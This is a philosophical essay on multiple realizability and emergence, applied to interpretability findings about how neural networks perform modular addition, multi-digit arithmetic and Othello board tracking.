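Kim (1992) replies in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* that if the mechanisms have so little in common, the higher-level category can't support laws either. His example is jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Suppose people have examined millions of pieces of jade, all of them green, and then discover that every piece was jadeite. They have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about nephrite, so they can't be confident that jade in general is green.

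Ignoring this problem would let people confirm almost anything. A thousand green frogs would support the claim that everything that is a frog or a fire engine is green, which implies that fire engines are green. One could object that emeralds also divide into African and non-African ones, yet nobody doubts that emeralds in general are green. Kim replies that African emeralds are similar enough to other emeralds to be evidence about them.

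Pain may be more like jade. Psychologists might find that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. But if Martians feel pain through a completely different mechanism, that finding is little reason to expect the same of them. Kim concludes that psychology would break up into separate theories of human pain, reptile pain and so on.

He supports this with the principle that each instance of a higher-level property has exactly the causal powers of the mechanism that realises it. Denying the principle, he says, means accepting powers that "magically emerge" at the higher level. Multiple realizability gives no reason to believe in such powers. A string of beads and a dollar bill can both be money even though their matter and the people who use them can account for everything they do.

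In *Emergence Unscathed*, McClamrock rejects Kim's conclusion that categories with many mechanisms have no place in science. Kim seems to go too far, because mechanisms that differ in most respects can still be alike in the ones that matter for a particular generalisation. Fodor had already noted that physically different events can have the same effects on behaviour, and that a lower-level theory may explain why. For example, beads and banknotes can both be used as money, and shopkeepers can give change in either, although the two burn differently. A category may therefore support some generalisations and not others, so scientists have to check them one at a time.

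### One mechanism at a time

Kim proposes local reduction, which uses a separate bridge law for each type of system. These laws would link pain to one physical state in humans, another in reptiles and another in Martians, rather than to a single state in all of them. Scientists could then derive the laws of human pain from human neurophysiology, and do the same for the others.

One objection is that even two people's brains differ, and one person's brain changes with age or injury. Kim answers that people are probably similar enough for the research to be worthwhile. If they weren't, each person's psychology would still reduce to that person's brain, though working out how might not be worth the effort.

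Local reduction leaves open what all pains have in common, a question that Kim takes from the philosopher Ned Block. One answer is that they share a pattern of causes and effects. Kim thinks pain in general is either the property of being in one or another of the realising states or only a useful concept that doesn't pick out a single property. Neither option adds a primitive property. The question is easier for addition. Adding networks have in common that they give the right sums, and the mechanism in each network is enough to explain why it does.

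Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, doubts that Fodor's lists prevent even a general reduction. The bridging statements and physical laws in the right-hand column of the table logically entail that S brings about T. Fodor would object that the bridging statements aren't laws. But if each P has to lead to a Q, and the lists of Ps and Qs are complete, then S has to lead to T, and it is hard to see what is still mysterious. Sober also questions the claim that a law can't be a list. For example, the law that water at a certain pressure boils above 100 °C covers 101 °C, 102 °C and so on. A defender of Fodor can reply that the water boils by the same process each time. Sober grants this but doesn't see why it should matter.

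The short law does have the advantage of covering many cases at once. Putnam's example is a square peg, 15/16 of an inch wide, that goes through a square hole 1 inch wide but not through a round hole 1 inch across. He thought the shapes explain this and a description of all the particles explains it terribly or not at all. Sober replies that the description of the particles explains too much, whereas saying that the peg goes through because it is green would explain nothing.

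Sober thinks that general explanations have breadth, detailed ones have depth, and choosing between them is a matter of taste. "Taste" seems a bit too weak, since the better explanation often depends on what someone wants to do. A carpenter fitting a peg into a hole needs to know the peg's shape, while a cancer researcher needs to know which substance in cigarette smoke causes tumours, even if more than one does.

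### Two ways to add on a circle

Small networks that learn modular addition are a good test for these arguments because researchers know some of their mechanisms in detail. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed places numbers on circles and adds their angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this method the clock and report discovering another, which they call the pizza. They trained two types of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. The standard type learned the clock, while the type with attention fixed to weight both numbers equally learned the pizza.

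The pizza method uses the point halfway between the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the point halfway between 0 and 4. The point halfway between 6 and 10 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 (16 counts as 4 on the clock), and their halfway points all lie on the line from 2 to 8. Every possible answer has a line like this, so the network can find the answer by identifying the line closest to the halfway point. The regions around the lines look like slices of a pizza.

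Numbers on opposite sides of the circle cause a problem. 11 and 5 also add up to 4, but their halfway point is the centre, where all the lines meet. The clock's score for a candidate answer *c* is again cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), with *w* equal to 30° here. The pizza's score is the same number multiplied by |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, which is close to 0 when *a* and *b* are nearly opposite. With a single circle, the right answer gets these scores:

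| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 0 + 4 = 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 11 + 5 = 4 | 1 | 0 |

For 11 + 5, the right answer and every wrong answer score 0, so the scores can't distinguish them. The network avoids this problem by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle can be close together on another.

Zhong and colleagues confirmed that the second network used the pizza algorithm by isolating its circles. For each of its three main circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, while the clock formula explained only about 75%. The network got 32.8% of the sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. The clock network got 100% right with three circles.

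The design of a network largely determined which of the two methods it learned. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention, networks with attention below a certain strength tended to learn the pizza method, and those above it tended to learn the clock method. They argue that the clock method has to multiply the coordinates of the two numbers, which attention makes possible, while the pizza method needs only absolute values, which ordinary units can easily compute.

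Both full networks get every sum right, so knowing that a network can add modulo 59 is enough to predict its answers. Other generalisations run into Kim's problem with jade. Someone who had studied only the clock network might think that any adding network works perfectly with three circles, but the pizza network doesn't. If all clocks and pizzas behaved like these two, a group of networks that was 70% clocks would have an average accuracy of 97.4% with three circles, and a group that was 30% clocks would have an average of 94.0%. The average would depend on the mixture of mechanisms and wouldn't follow from the ability to add.

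Local reduction works well for these two networks, but many others fit neither description neatly. Only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in clear circles, and only 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and some may have had slightly imperfect circles, because Zhong and colleagues used a strict cutoff. They left the non-circular methods for later research.

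### Rules of thumb in language models

Language models seem to add in a messier way. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models with about 6 to 70 billion parameters: Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. They gave the models short problems such as "226 − 68 =", without solved examples, and used the ones the models got right to look for the circuit that does the arithmetic. They replaced one component's activation with its activation on a different problem and measured how much this changed the probabilities of the two problems' answers.

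In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy information about the numbers and the operation to the end of an arithmetic problem, where the later layers compute the answer. Researchers tested this circuit by replacing all activations outside it with their averages. On a scale where the whole model scores 1 and a model with all its activations averaged scores 0, the circuit scored 0.96. A high score required only about 200 units, or 1.5%, in each of the later layers.

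Most of these units follow simple rules of thumb. One is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and makes answers in that range more likely. Others respond to a range of values for one of the operands, or to whether it is even. The problem 226 − 68 fits several such rules, and their small contributions together make 158 the most likely answer. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the units to at least one type of rule.

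Nikankin and colleagues then switched off all the units that followed a particular rule. Accuracy on problems that fitted the rule fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other problems fell by less. Many answers were still correct because each problem relies on several rules. When the researchers switched off 25 units per layer in Pythia, chosen for their relevance to each problem, its accuracy dropped to nearly zero. This is strong evidence that the units matter, but the list of rules is less certain, because the researchers defined the types of rule themselves and a match of just over 60% could be enough to count a unit as following a rule.

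On this account, even a single model realises addition in many ways, because different sums rely on different combinations of units. The account also illustrates Fodor's point about exceptions, because the mechanism that explains the model's correct answers also helps to explain its errors. For the problems Llama3-8B got wrong, the relevant units together gave the correct number less support than for the problems it got right. The researchers had first suspected that too few rules applied to the problems it got wrong, but slightly more relevant units were available for those problems on average.

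In 2025, Anthropic described a similar division of labour in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates that the answer is around 92, while a parallel path uses the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit is 5. The answer is 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, Claude's reply described the school method of carrying the 1, so a model's own explanation is poor evidence of its mechanism.

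Small transformers can combine several methods too. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) cites Quirke and Barez's finding that transformers split the addition of long numbers into a separate stream for each digit and use different algorithms for different positions.

### One algorithm or several?

Whether two mechanisms count as different depends on how much detail the description includes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, the numbers from 0 to 14 that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 are 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14. Only 14 also leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, so the two remainders together identify it. A network could add modulo 15 by working out the sum's two remainders separately and then combining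 them.

This can't work exactly for 59, which is prime, and the paper proposes that networks use an approximate version. Each unit in the first layer is active when the answer belongs to a certain group of numbers that are close together on one circle. Each circle puts different numbers next to each other, so a few groups are enough to single out the right answer. The number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. According to the paper's formula, five randomly chosen circles are enough for a modulus of 59 to give the right answer a 90% chance of beating every other answer by at least a tenth of its score. For a modulus a hundred times larger, nine are enough.

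The researchers tested this on "clock" and "pizza" transformers and on simpler networks without attention, all with one to four layers. In the simpler networks, they could replace the input to every unit with a sum of sine waves, and the networks still got every answer right. The deeper layers of the transformers needed a more complicated formula. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, the networks more often used circles that correspond to exact remainders.

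If this is right, Fodor's list of mechanisms for modular addition is less wild than it looked. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* describes an early objection of this type, that apparently different mechanisms may share a property. Fodor could correctly reply that the common algorithm is itself a higher-level description, which leaves out how particular weights carry it out. But researchers can derive the description from each network's weights, so it doesn't require a primitive property.

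It is less clear how far large language models converge. Nikankin and colleagues report similar results for all four models they studied, and the path in Claude that estimates the size of a sum resembles the units they found that respond to particular ranges of results. Zhou and colleagues found that language models add with the help of wave-like patterns, as the small networks do, but Nikankin and colleagues think these patterns are only part of the mechanism. Two models can also follow the same types of rule with different circuits, because they may use different ranges and combine the rules differently.

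If every language model turned out to add in its own way, the ability to add would be a distinct type, one that doesn't match any single type of circuit. Each model would still add by means of its own circuit, and each right answer would have an explanation in terms of that circuit. Multiple realizability can't show more than this, because the argument itself normally assumes that the lower-level facts fix the higher-level ones in every case. Sober points out that, on this assumption, someone who knows all the physical facts at one time can't improve their predictions by also learning the higher-level facts at that time:

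Pr(later event | physical facts and higher-level facts) = Pr(later event | physical facts)

Someone who already knows a network's weights, input and hardware therefore gains nothing from learning that it can add. But someone who knows only that a network can add modulo 59 can't tell whether it uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm, or how many sums it would still get right if only three of the circles in its embeddings were kept.

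## What do higher-level descriptions add if nothing fundamental is new?

Saying that a network can add leaves out nearly everything about it, and leaving out detail can make a description useful. A litre of air holds more than 10^22 molecules, and nobody could track them all to work out how hard the air in a tyre pushes outwards, so engineers measure the pressure instead. Many philosophers and physicists regard properties like pressure as real even though no theory has to treat them as fundamental. A model's ability to add might be real in the same way, even if the weights determine every answer.

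### Summaries that still predict

Pressure comes from molecules hitting the walls of their container. In a thin gas it depends on the number of molecules *N*, the volume *V* and the molecules' average energy of motion *E*:

*P* = (2/3) · (*N*/*V*) · *E*

The formula doesn't include the position of any particular molecule. If a piston slowly halves the volume while the temperature stays the same, the pressure doubles for practically every arrangement the molecules could be in. This is an example of coarse-graining, which replaces many detailed variables with a few summary variables that still predict behaviour.

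A summary screens off the details if learning them wouldn't improve the prediction of someone who already knows the summary:

Pr(later pressure | summary and details) = Pr(later pressure | summary)

This can be true alongside Sober's equation, in which the physical facts make the higher-level ones redundant, even though it looks like the reverse. The details are enough to predict everything about the gas, including where a particular molecule will be in a second. The summary isn't enough to predict that, but it is enough to predict the pressure.

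In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell treat a summary of this kind as the minimum requirement for emergence. They list five conditions and use the word "emergence" when at least some of them hold:

| Condition | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding more parts of the same kind reorganises the system, and a new, shorter description fits it |
| Criticality | The system changes rapidly, as water does when it freezes, and its new organisation fits a new description |
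| Compression | The system itself uses compressed representations to work more accurately or efficiently |
| Novel bases | The system acquires a new "alphabet" of elements for encoding regularities |
| Generalisation | Abilities that arose from one task help with different tasks |

They also distinguish two types of system. In "knowledge-out" systems, many simple and nearly identical parts produce something complicated. Quartz, for example, produces a voltage when squeezed because of how its silicon and oxygen atoms are bonded, and nobody designed the atoms to do this. "Knowledge-in" systems, such as brains, economies and language models, take in a lot of structure from their surroundings. Training adjusts each of a language model's weights individually, so a complicated result is less surprising.

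Krakauer and colleagues still allow for emergence in knowledge-in systems, including flocks of birds, but they want to see both the local mechanism and the summary it supports. They add that a property "programmed" by extensive training would hardly be called emergent. That seems to mix up two questions, because how a network got its weights doesn't affect whether a short summary predicts what it does with them.

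A jump on a benchmark doesn't meet any of the five conditions by itself. One of them, criticality, requires a new organisation as well as a rapid change. Krakauer and colleagues don't count it as emergence when a program suddenly works because a programmer has written its last loop. They also note that physicists can change the temperature of water and nothing else, whereas "scale" covers an enormous number of weights and pieces of text that all change together. They take the sudden improvement in BERT's grammar more seriously, because a new pattern of attention to grammatically related words appeared at the same time.

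The small network that learned modular addition may be a better example than any they discuss. Its sines and cosines are a new alphabet, and a handful of frequencies summarise what it does. These frequencies also screen off the details well, since the network predicts better when everything else is removed from its output. Nobody has found such a summary for three-digit addition in GPT-3.

### A board inside the network

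The best-known candidate for a summary inside a language model comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 grid, and each new disc must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares such as C4, without giving it the rules or any picture of the board. After training, its most likely next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Memorising games can't explain this, because when the researchers left out all games with one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate was still only 0.02% on games the network had never seen.

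Li and colleagues then looked for a representation of the board inside the network. They trained probes, which are small programs, to read from the activations whether a given square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, were wrong more than 20% of the time. Probes with an additional layer were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

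In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found why the simpler probes had failed. The network represents discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right up to 99.6% of the time.

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Li and colleagues also edited the activations until the probe gave a different colour for one square. They then let the network finish its calculation and compared its most likely moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each missing or extra move as an error. Over 1,000 positions, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues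 did slightly better on ordinary positions, with 0.10 errors, just by adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations.

Krakauer and colleagues call the evidence that the internal board causes the predictions "only weak". *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats the same experiments as confirming that it does, which seems closer to the truth. The experiments with impossible boards are particularly convincing, because the network couldn't have learned the legal moves for those boards from any game. But the network can also predict moves without the complete board, since from about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the right moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Perhaps simpler clues are enough once few squares are empty.

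An Othello position, together with whose turn it is, summarizes everything about the earlier moves that affects which moves are legal. Different orders of moves can lead to the same position. A position takes about 101 bits to write down, while the probes decode it from 512 numbers. If the network relied on the board alone, it would make identical predictions for any two games that reach the same position with the same player to move. The shortcuts late in the game suggest that the network only roughly fits this description.

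Later work has mostly strengthened the case that the model represents the board. Much of a position can be predicted without working out which discs have changed colour, so a probe could look better than it is. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore first measured how well the position can be predicted from a board on which discs never change colour. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" still achieved 92% of the possible improvement over that baseline. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned very similar board features.

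### One board, many rules

The network may not work out the board in a compact way. Lin and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, suggest that it combines many rules of thumb, each for a small part of the board. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the result. Lin and colleagues also found 610 units that detect almost perfectly whether one of a few patterns of discs makes a particular move legal.

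Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. Short rules described 913 of the 2,048 units in one layer fairly well. Each rule is a list of alternatives, such as "either these three squares look like this or those three look like that". They then switched off the units for one pattern at a time. For squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7% of cases where that pattern made the move legal, and in 0.76% of cases where a different pattern did. So the units matter, but the move usually remained fairly likely, and the researchers conclude that they haven't found all the mechanisms involved.

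A reader's comment on Lin and colleagues' post questions whether a bag of rules is the opposite of an algorithm. An ordinary program for finding legal moves might loop over the squares and check each one. If a computer did all the checks at once, they would look like many unrelated rules, even though a few lines of code had generated them. The Othello network has only eight layers for games of up to 60 moves, so it has to do a lot in parallel.

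Even if no short program lies behind the rules, the internal board can still be a good summary of their combined result. The probes and edits show that the network represents the board and that this representation affects its moves, and the rules partly explain how the network produces it. What else follows is more controversial. The AI researcher Andrew Ng drew on the Othello work to argue that language models build world models and, with some qualifications, understand the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the network uses a representation of the board but argues that calling it a "world model" doesn't justify crediting the network with anything more.

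### Changes in the weights

Krakauer and colleagues find one result from image networks more persuasive as evidence of emergence than the jumps in language models. As a network grows, its error on new data sometimes falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. They don't count double descent alone as emergence, because ordinary regression can show it too. But they cite unpublished work by Florentin Guth and Brice Ménard, who found that the organisation of the weights changes at the peak between the two descents.

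The change concerns the directions along which a layer's weights vary, ranked by importance. Before the peak, importance falls exponentially with rank. If it halves at each step, the tenth direction is 1/512 as important as the first. After the peak, importance falls much more slowly, following a power law. If it is proportional to 1/rank, the tenth direction is a tenth as important as the first. Many more directions then contribute, which would be a real reorganisation and not just a better score.

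Other work makes this plausible but doesn't settle it. *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (2023) finds that the leading directions in image networks fall off exponentially, followed by a tail that looks like random noise. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) derives the pattern of the weights mathematically for two simple types of network and links it to how well the network handles new data. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) draws a close analogy between the peak in double descent and a phase transition, but says there is no complete theory yet.

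A power law alone proves little. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) reports that the activations in several image networks nearly followed a power law in every layer, even before training. This doesn't contradict Guth and Ménard's result, which concerns weights, but it means researchers need to show that the pattern changes and that the change comes with a new ability.

Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, compared image networks trained on different collections of photographs. The individual weights differed, but after they aligned the networks, the main directions were similar over a range of layers. A description based on these directions can therefore apply to several networks with different weights. Nobody has shown that this also holds for large language models' ability to add.

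### Real patterns

Daniel Dennett argued in his 1991 article "Real Patterns" that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing every detail, even if the description isn't perfectly accurate. One of his examples is the centre of mass. Carroll and Parola (2024) explain in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean* that astronomers can predict the Earth's path around the Sun from the position and momentum of the centre of mass of each body in the solar system, ignoring nearly everything else about those bodies. Most ways of discarding information would ruin the prediction, and this one works because of facts about the particles, not about astronomers.

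Dennett's idea fits addition in GPT-3 well. Since a three-digit sum has 1,799 possible answers, listing a model's answers to all 810,000 sums takes about 10.8 bits each, or 8.76 million bits altogether. One could instead say that the model adds, mark the sums it gets wrong, and list only its answers to those. Suppose that the scores from OpenAI's test hold for all the sums and that the wrong answers follow no pattern of their own:

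| Parameters | Sums right | Bits for "it adds" plus corrections | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | 1% | 8.74 million | 0.3% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 8.38 million | 4% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 2.34 million | 73% |

By this measure, the pattern is barely present in the two smaller models and very strong in the largest. It also comes in degrees, which a primitive property presumably wouldn't. It is a fact about each model's outputs and would remain one even if the other two models didn't exist.

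### Can a summary have more causal power than the details?

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel went further and proposed that a summary of a system can score higher than a detailed description on a measure called effective information. He calls this causal emergence. Effective information is the number of bits that a system's present state provides about its next state if someone sets the system to each of its states equally often.

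Suppose a machine has four states. From state 1, 2 or 3 it moves at random to one of these three, and from state 4 it always stays in 4. Setting it to 4 provides 2 bits of information about the next state, because it singles out one of four equally common next states. Setting it to 1, 2 or 3 provides only 0.42 bits, because it rules out only state 4. The average over the four states is 0.81 bits. If we call states 1, 2 and 3 "A" and state 4 "B", then A always leads to A and B always leads to B. The present state now provides 1 bit, so the summary seems to have gained 0.19 bits.

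The main criticism is that the two calculations set up the machine differently. Setting it to A and B equally often means setting it to state 4 half the time, instead of a quarter of the time. If the detailed calculation does the same, the gain disappears:

| Description | How often each state is set | Bits about the next state |
|---|---|---|
| Four states | A quarter of the time each | 0.81 |
| A and B | Half of the time each | 1 |
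| Four states | State 4 half of the time, the others a sixth each | 1 |

This always happens, because merging states can't add information about what comes next if each state is set as often in one calculation as in the other. One can defend setting every state equally often as a neutral way to test what each one does, but what counts as equal depends on how one divides the states. The measure is a reasonable way to look for efficient summaries, but a high score for a language model wouldn't show that the whole model can do anything its weights can't.

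### Types of emergence

Carroll and Parola classify emergence by how the states at the two levels are related, and avoid words like "surprising" and "novel". Their basic test compares two ways of getting a summary of a system at a later time. For a gas, we can summarise the molecules now and apply the gas laws to that summary, or let the molecules move and summarise them afterwards. If the results agree, at least approximately, the gas laws emerge from the molecules.

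| Type | Relation between the levels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, featureless | The summary passes the test, but the lower level has no natural division into parts | Classical physics from quantum physics |
| 1a, direct | Each higher-level thing consists of particular parts, and a short formula gives its state | A planet's centre of mass |
| 1b, incompressible | The same, but no short formula exists | Moving shapes in the Game of Life |
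| 2, nonlocal | The higher-level state depends on many scattered parts | An international treaty |
| 3, augmented | The higher level has variables that the lower-level state doesn't fix | Consciousness, on some theories |

The modular addition network passes the test because adding two angles on paper gives nearly the same result as running the network and reading the angle from its activations. The angles are spread over hundreds of units, so Type 2 seems to fit best. The Othello board is similar.

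Carroll and Parola also include in Type 2 a much stranger possibility, an extra term in the laws for particles that is zero in small experiments but becomes nonzero when atoms form a brain. They know of no reason in physics to expect this, but they classify it as weak emergence because the particles' overall arrangement would still determine everything. It would in effect be a disjunctive law, with one rule for brains and another for everything else. Broad would have called the result emergent, and most strong emergentists, who accept supervenience, hold something closer to this than to Type 3. So weak emergence, as classified here, can still include new basic laws. For addition, the evidence that units follow the same rules in every network excludes such laws.

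### Kim's exclusion argument

Even if a pattern is real, it may not do anything. Kim's exclusion argument starts from assumptions that most defenders of weak emergence accept. Adapted from the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and applied to a model that can add, it runs:

1. The ability to add depends on the base, and having that base is enough for having the ability.
2. The ability is real.
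3. The ability is distinct from the base.
4. The ability causes things, such as the model's printing 722 in response to 437 + 285.
5. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause, so the base is already enough to make the model print 722.
6. The printing therefore has two separate causes, each sufficient on its own, as when two stones hit a window at the same moment.
7. It isn't plausible that this happens whenever a higher-level property causes something.
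8. At least one of the first five claims is therefore false.

The ability can cause a higher-level effect, such as a user's learning the answer, only by causing the physical events on which that effect depends. Those events already have a physical cause, so it doesn't help to say that the ability causes only other higher-level things.

Kim rejects the third claim and identifies the higher-level property with its base. Strong emergentists usually reject the fifth, while epiphenomenalists reject the fourth.

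Defenders of weak emergence try to keep all five claims while rejecting the sixth step. On Wilson's account, the ability has some of the base's powers and no others, so the model exercises only one power when it prints 722. Similarly, when someone lifts a box with her right arm, she and her arm both lift it, but we count only one lift. This answers the worry about double causes well, although Kim could reply that a property whose powers all belong to its base adds nothing.

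In *Not So Weak Emergence*, Paolini Paoletti asks why only certain sets of powers belong to a higher-level property. The power to answer 437 + 285 and the power to warm a chip by one degree also form a set, but nobody thinks a property corresponds to it. Real patterns suggest an answer, because a model that gets a thousand random sums right will probably get the next one right too, whereas we can't infer either power in that set from the other.

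Another reply, which the encyclopedia traces to Stephen Yablo among others, is that causes should make a difference to their effects. If one weight had been very slightly different, the model would almost certainly still have printed 722. If it hadn't been able to add, it would probably have printed something else. The model's ability to add therefore seems to explain why it printed 722 better than the exact list of weights does.

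This reply is weaker when applied to abilities. We count a model as able to add if it reliably gives right answers, so citing the ability to explain a right answer is nearly circular. Variables inside the network are better candidates for higher-level causes. The edits to the Othello model's internal board, for example, show which moves would have been likely if one square had been different. Kim could point out that every edit changes activations, so the base still does all the causing. Defenders of difference-making can agree, because they claim only that "this square is mine" describes the relevant part of the base better than a list of 512 numbers.

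### Only a way of describing the base?

According to the encyclopedia, John Heil and Alyssa Ney object to weak emergence on grounds of parsimony. They argue that if the basic physical facts determine everything else, there is no need to posit higher-level properties as well. Words like "cell" and "desire" can refer to types of physical arrangement. We can't do without such words in practice, but that may only be because our minds are limited. Some strong emergentists, including O'Connor, use the same reasoning to argue that a higher-level property must be more than weakly emergent to count as a real addition.

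In *Emergence explains nothing and is bad science*, Heil also complains that people use the word "emergence" to cover up gaps in their explanations. He wants scientists to show in detail how simple parts produce complex wholes. That is a fair criticism of anyone who says that a model can add because addition emerged, but not of the work on modular addition, which provides the details he asks for.

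The best reply to the parsimony argument is that people don't get to choose which summaries work. A physicist who represented the Earth by the average position of only those iron atoms that are moving north would predict its orbit badly. Heil and Ney could accept this and say that it is one more fact about the particles. The two sides would then agree about every prediction and law, and disagree only about whether to call the pattern an additional property.

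The same is true of addition. The table shows what each position implies if one applies it to a model's ability to add:

| Position | What the ability is | What causes the right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strong emergence | A primitive property of the whole model | The ability, through a power that the base lacks |
| Wilson's weak emergence | A real property that isn't primitive | The ability, through a power that it shares with the base |
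| Real patterns | A pattern in what the base does | The base, in a way that the pattern predicts |
| Kim | In each type of model, the mechanism that does the adding | That mechanism |
| Heil and Ney | A true description of the base | The base |

If researchers fully explained GPT-3's addition in terms of its weights, the explanation would challenge only the first position. Few people may hold that position about addition, and even Chalmers seems not to. Supporters of the other four could accept the explanation without changing their view on whether the model's ability to add is real.
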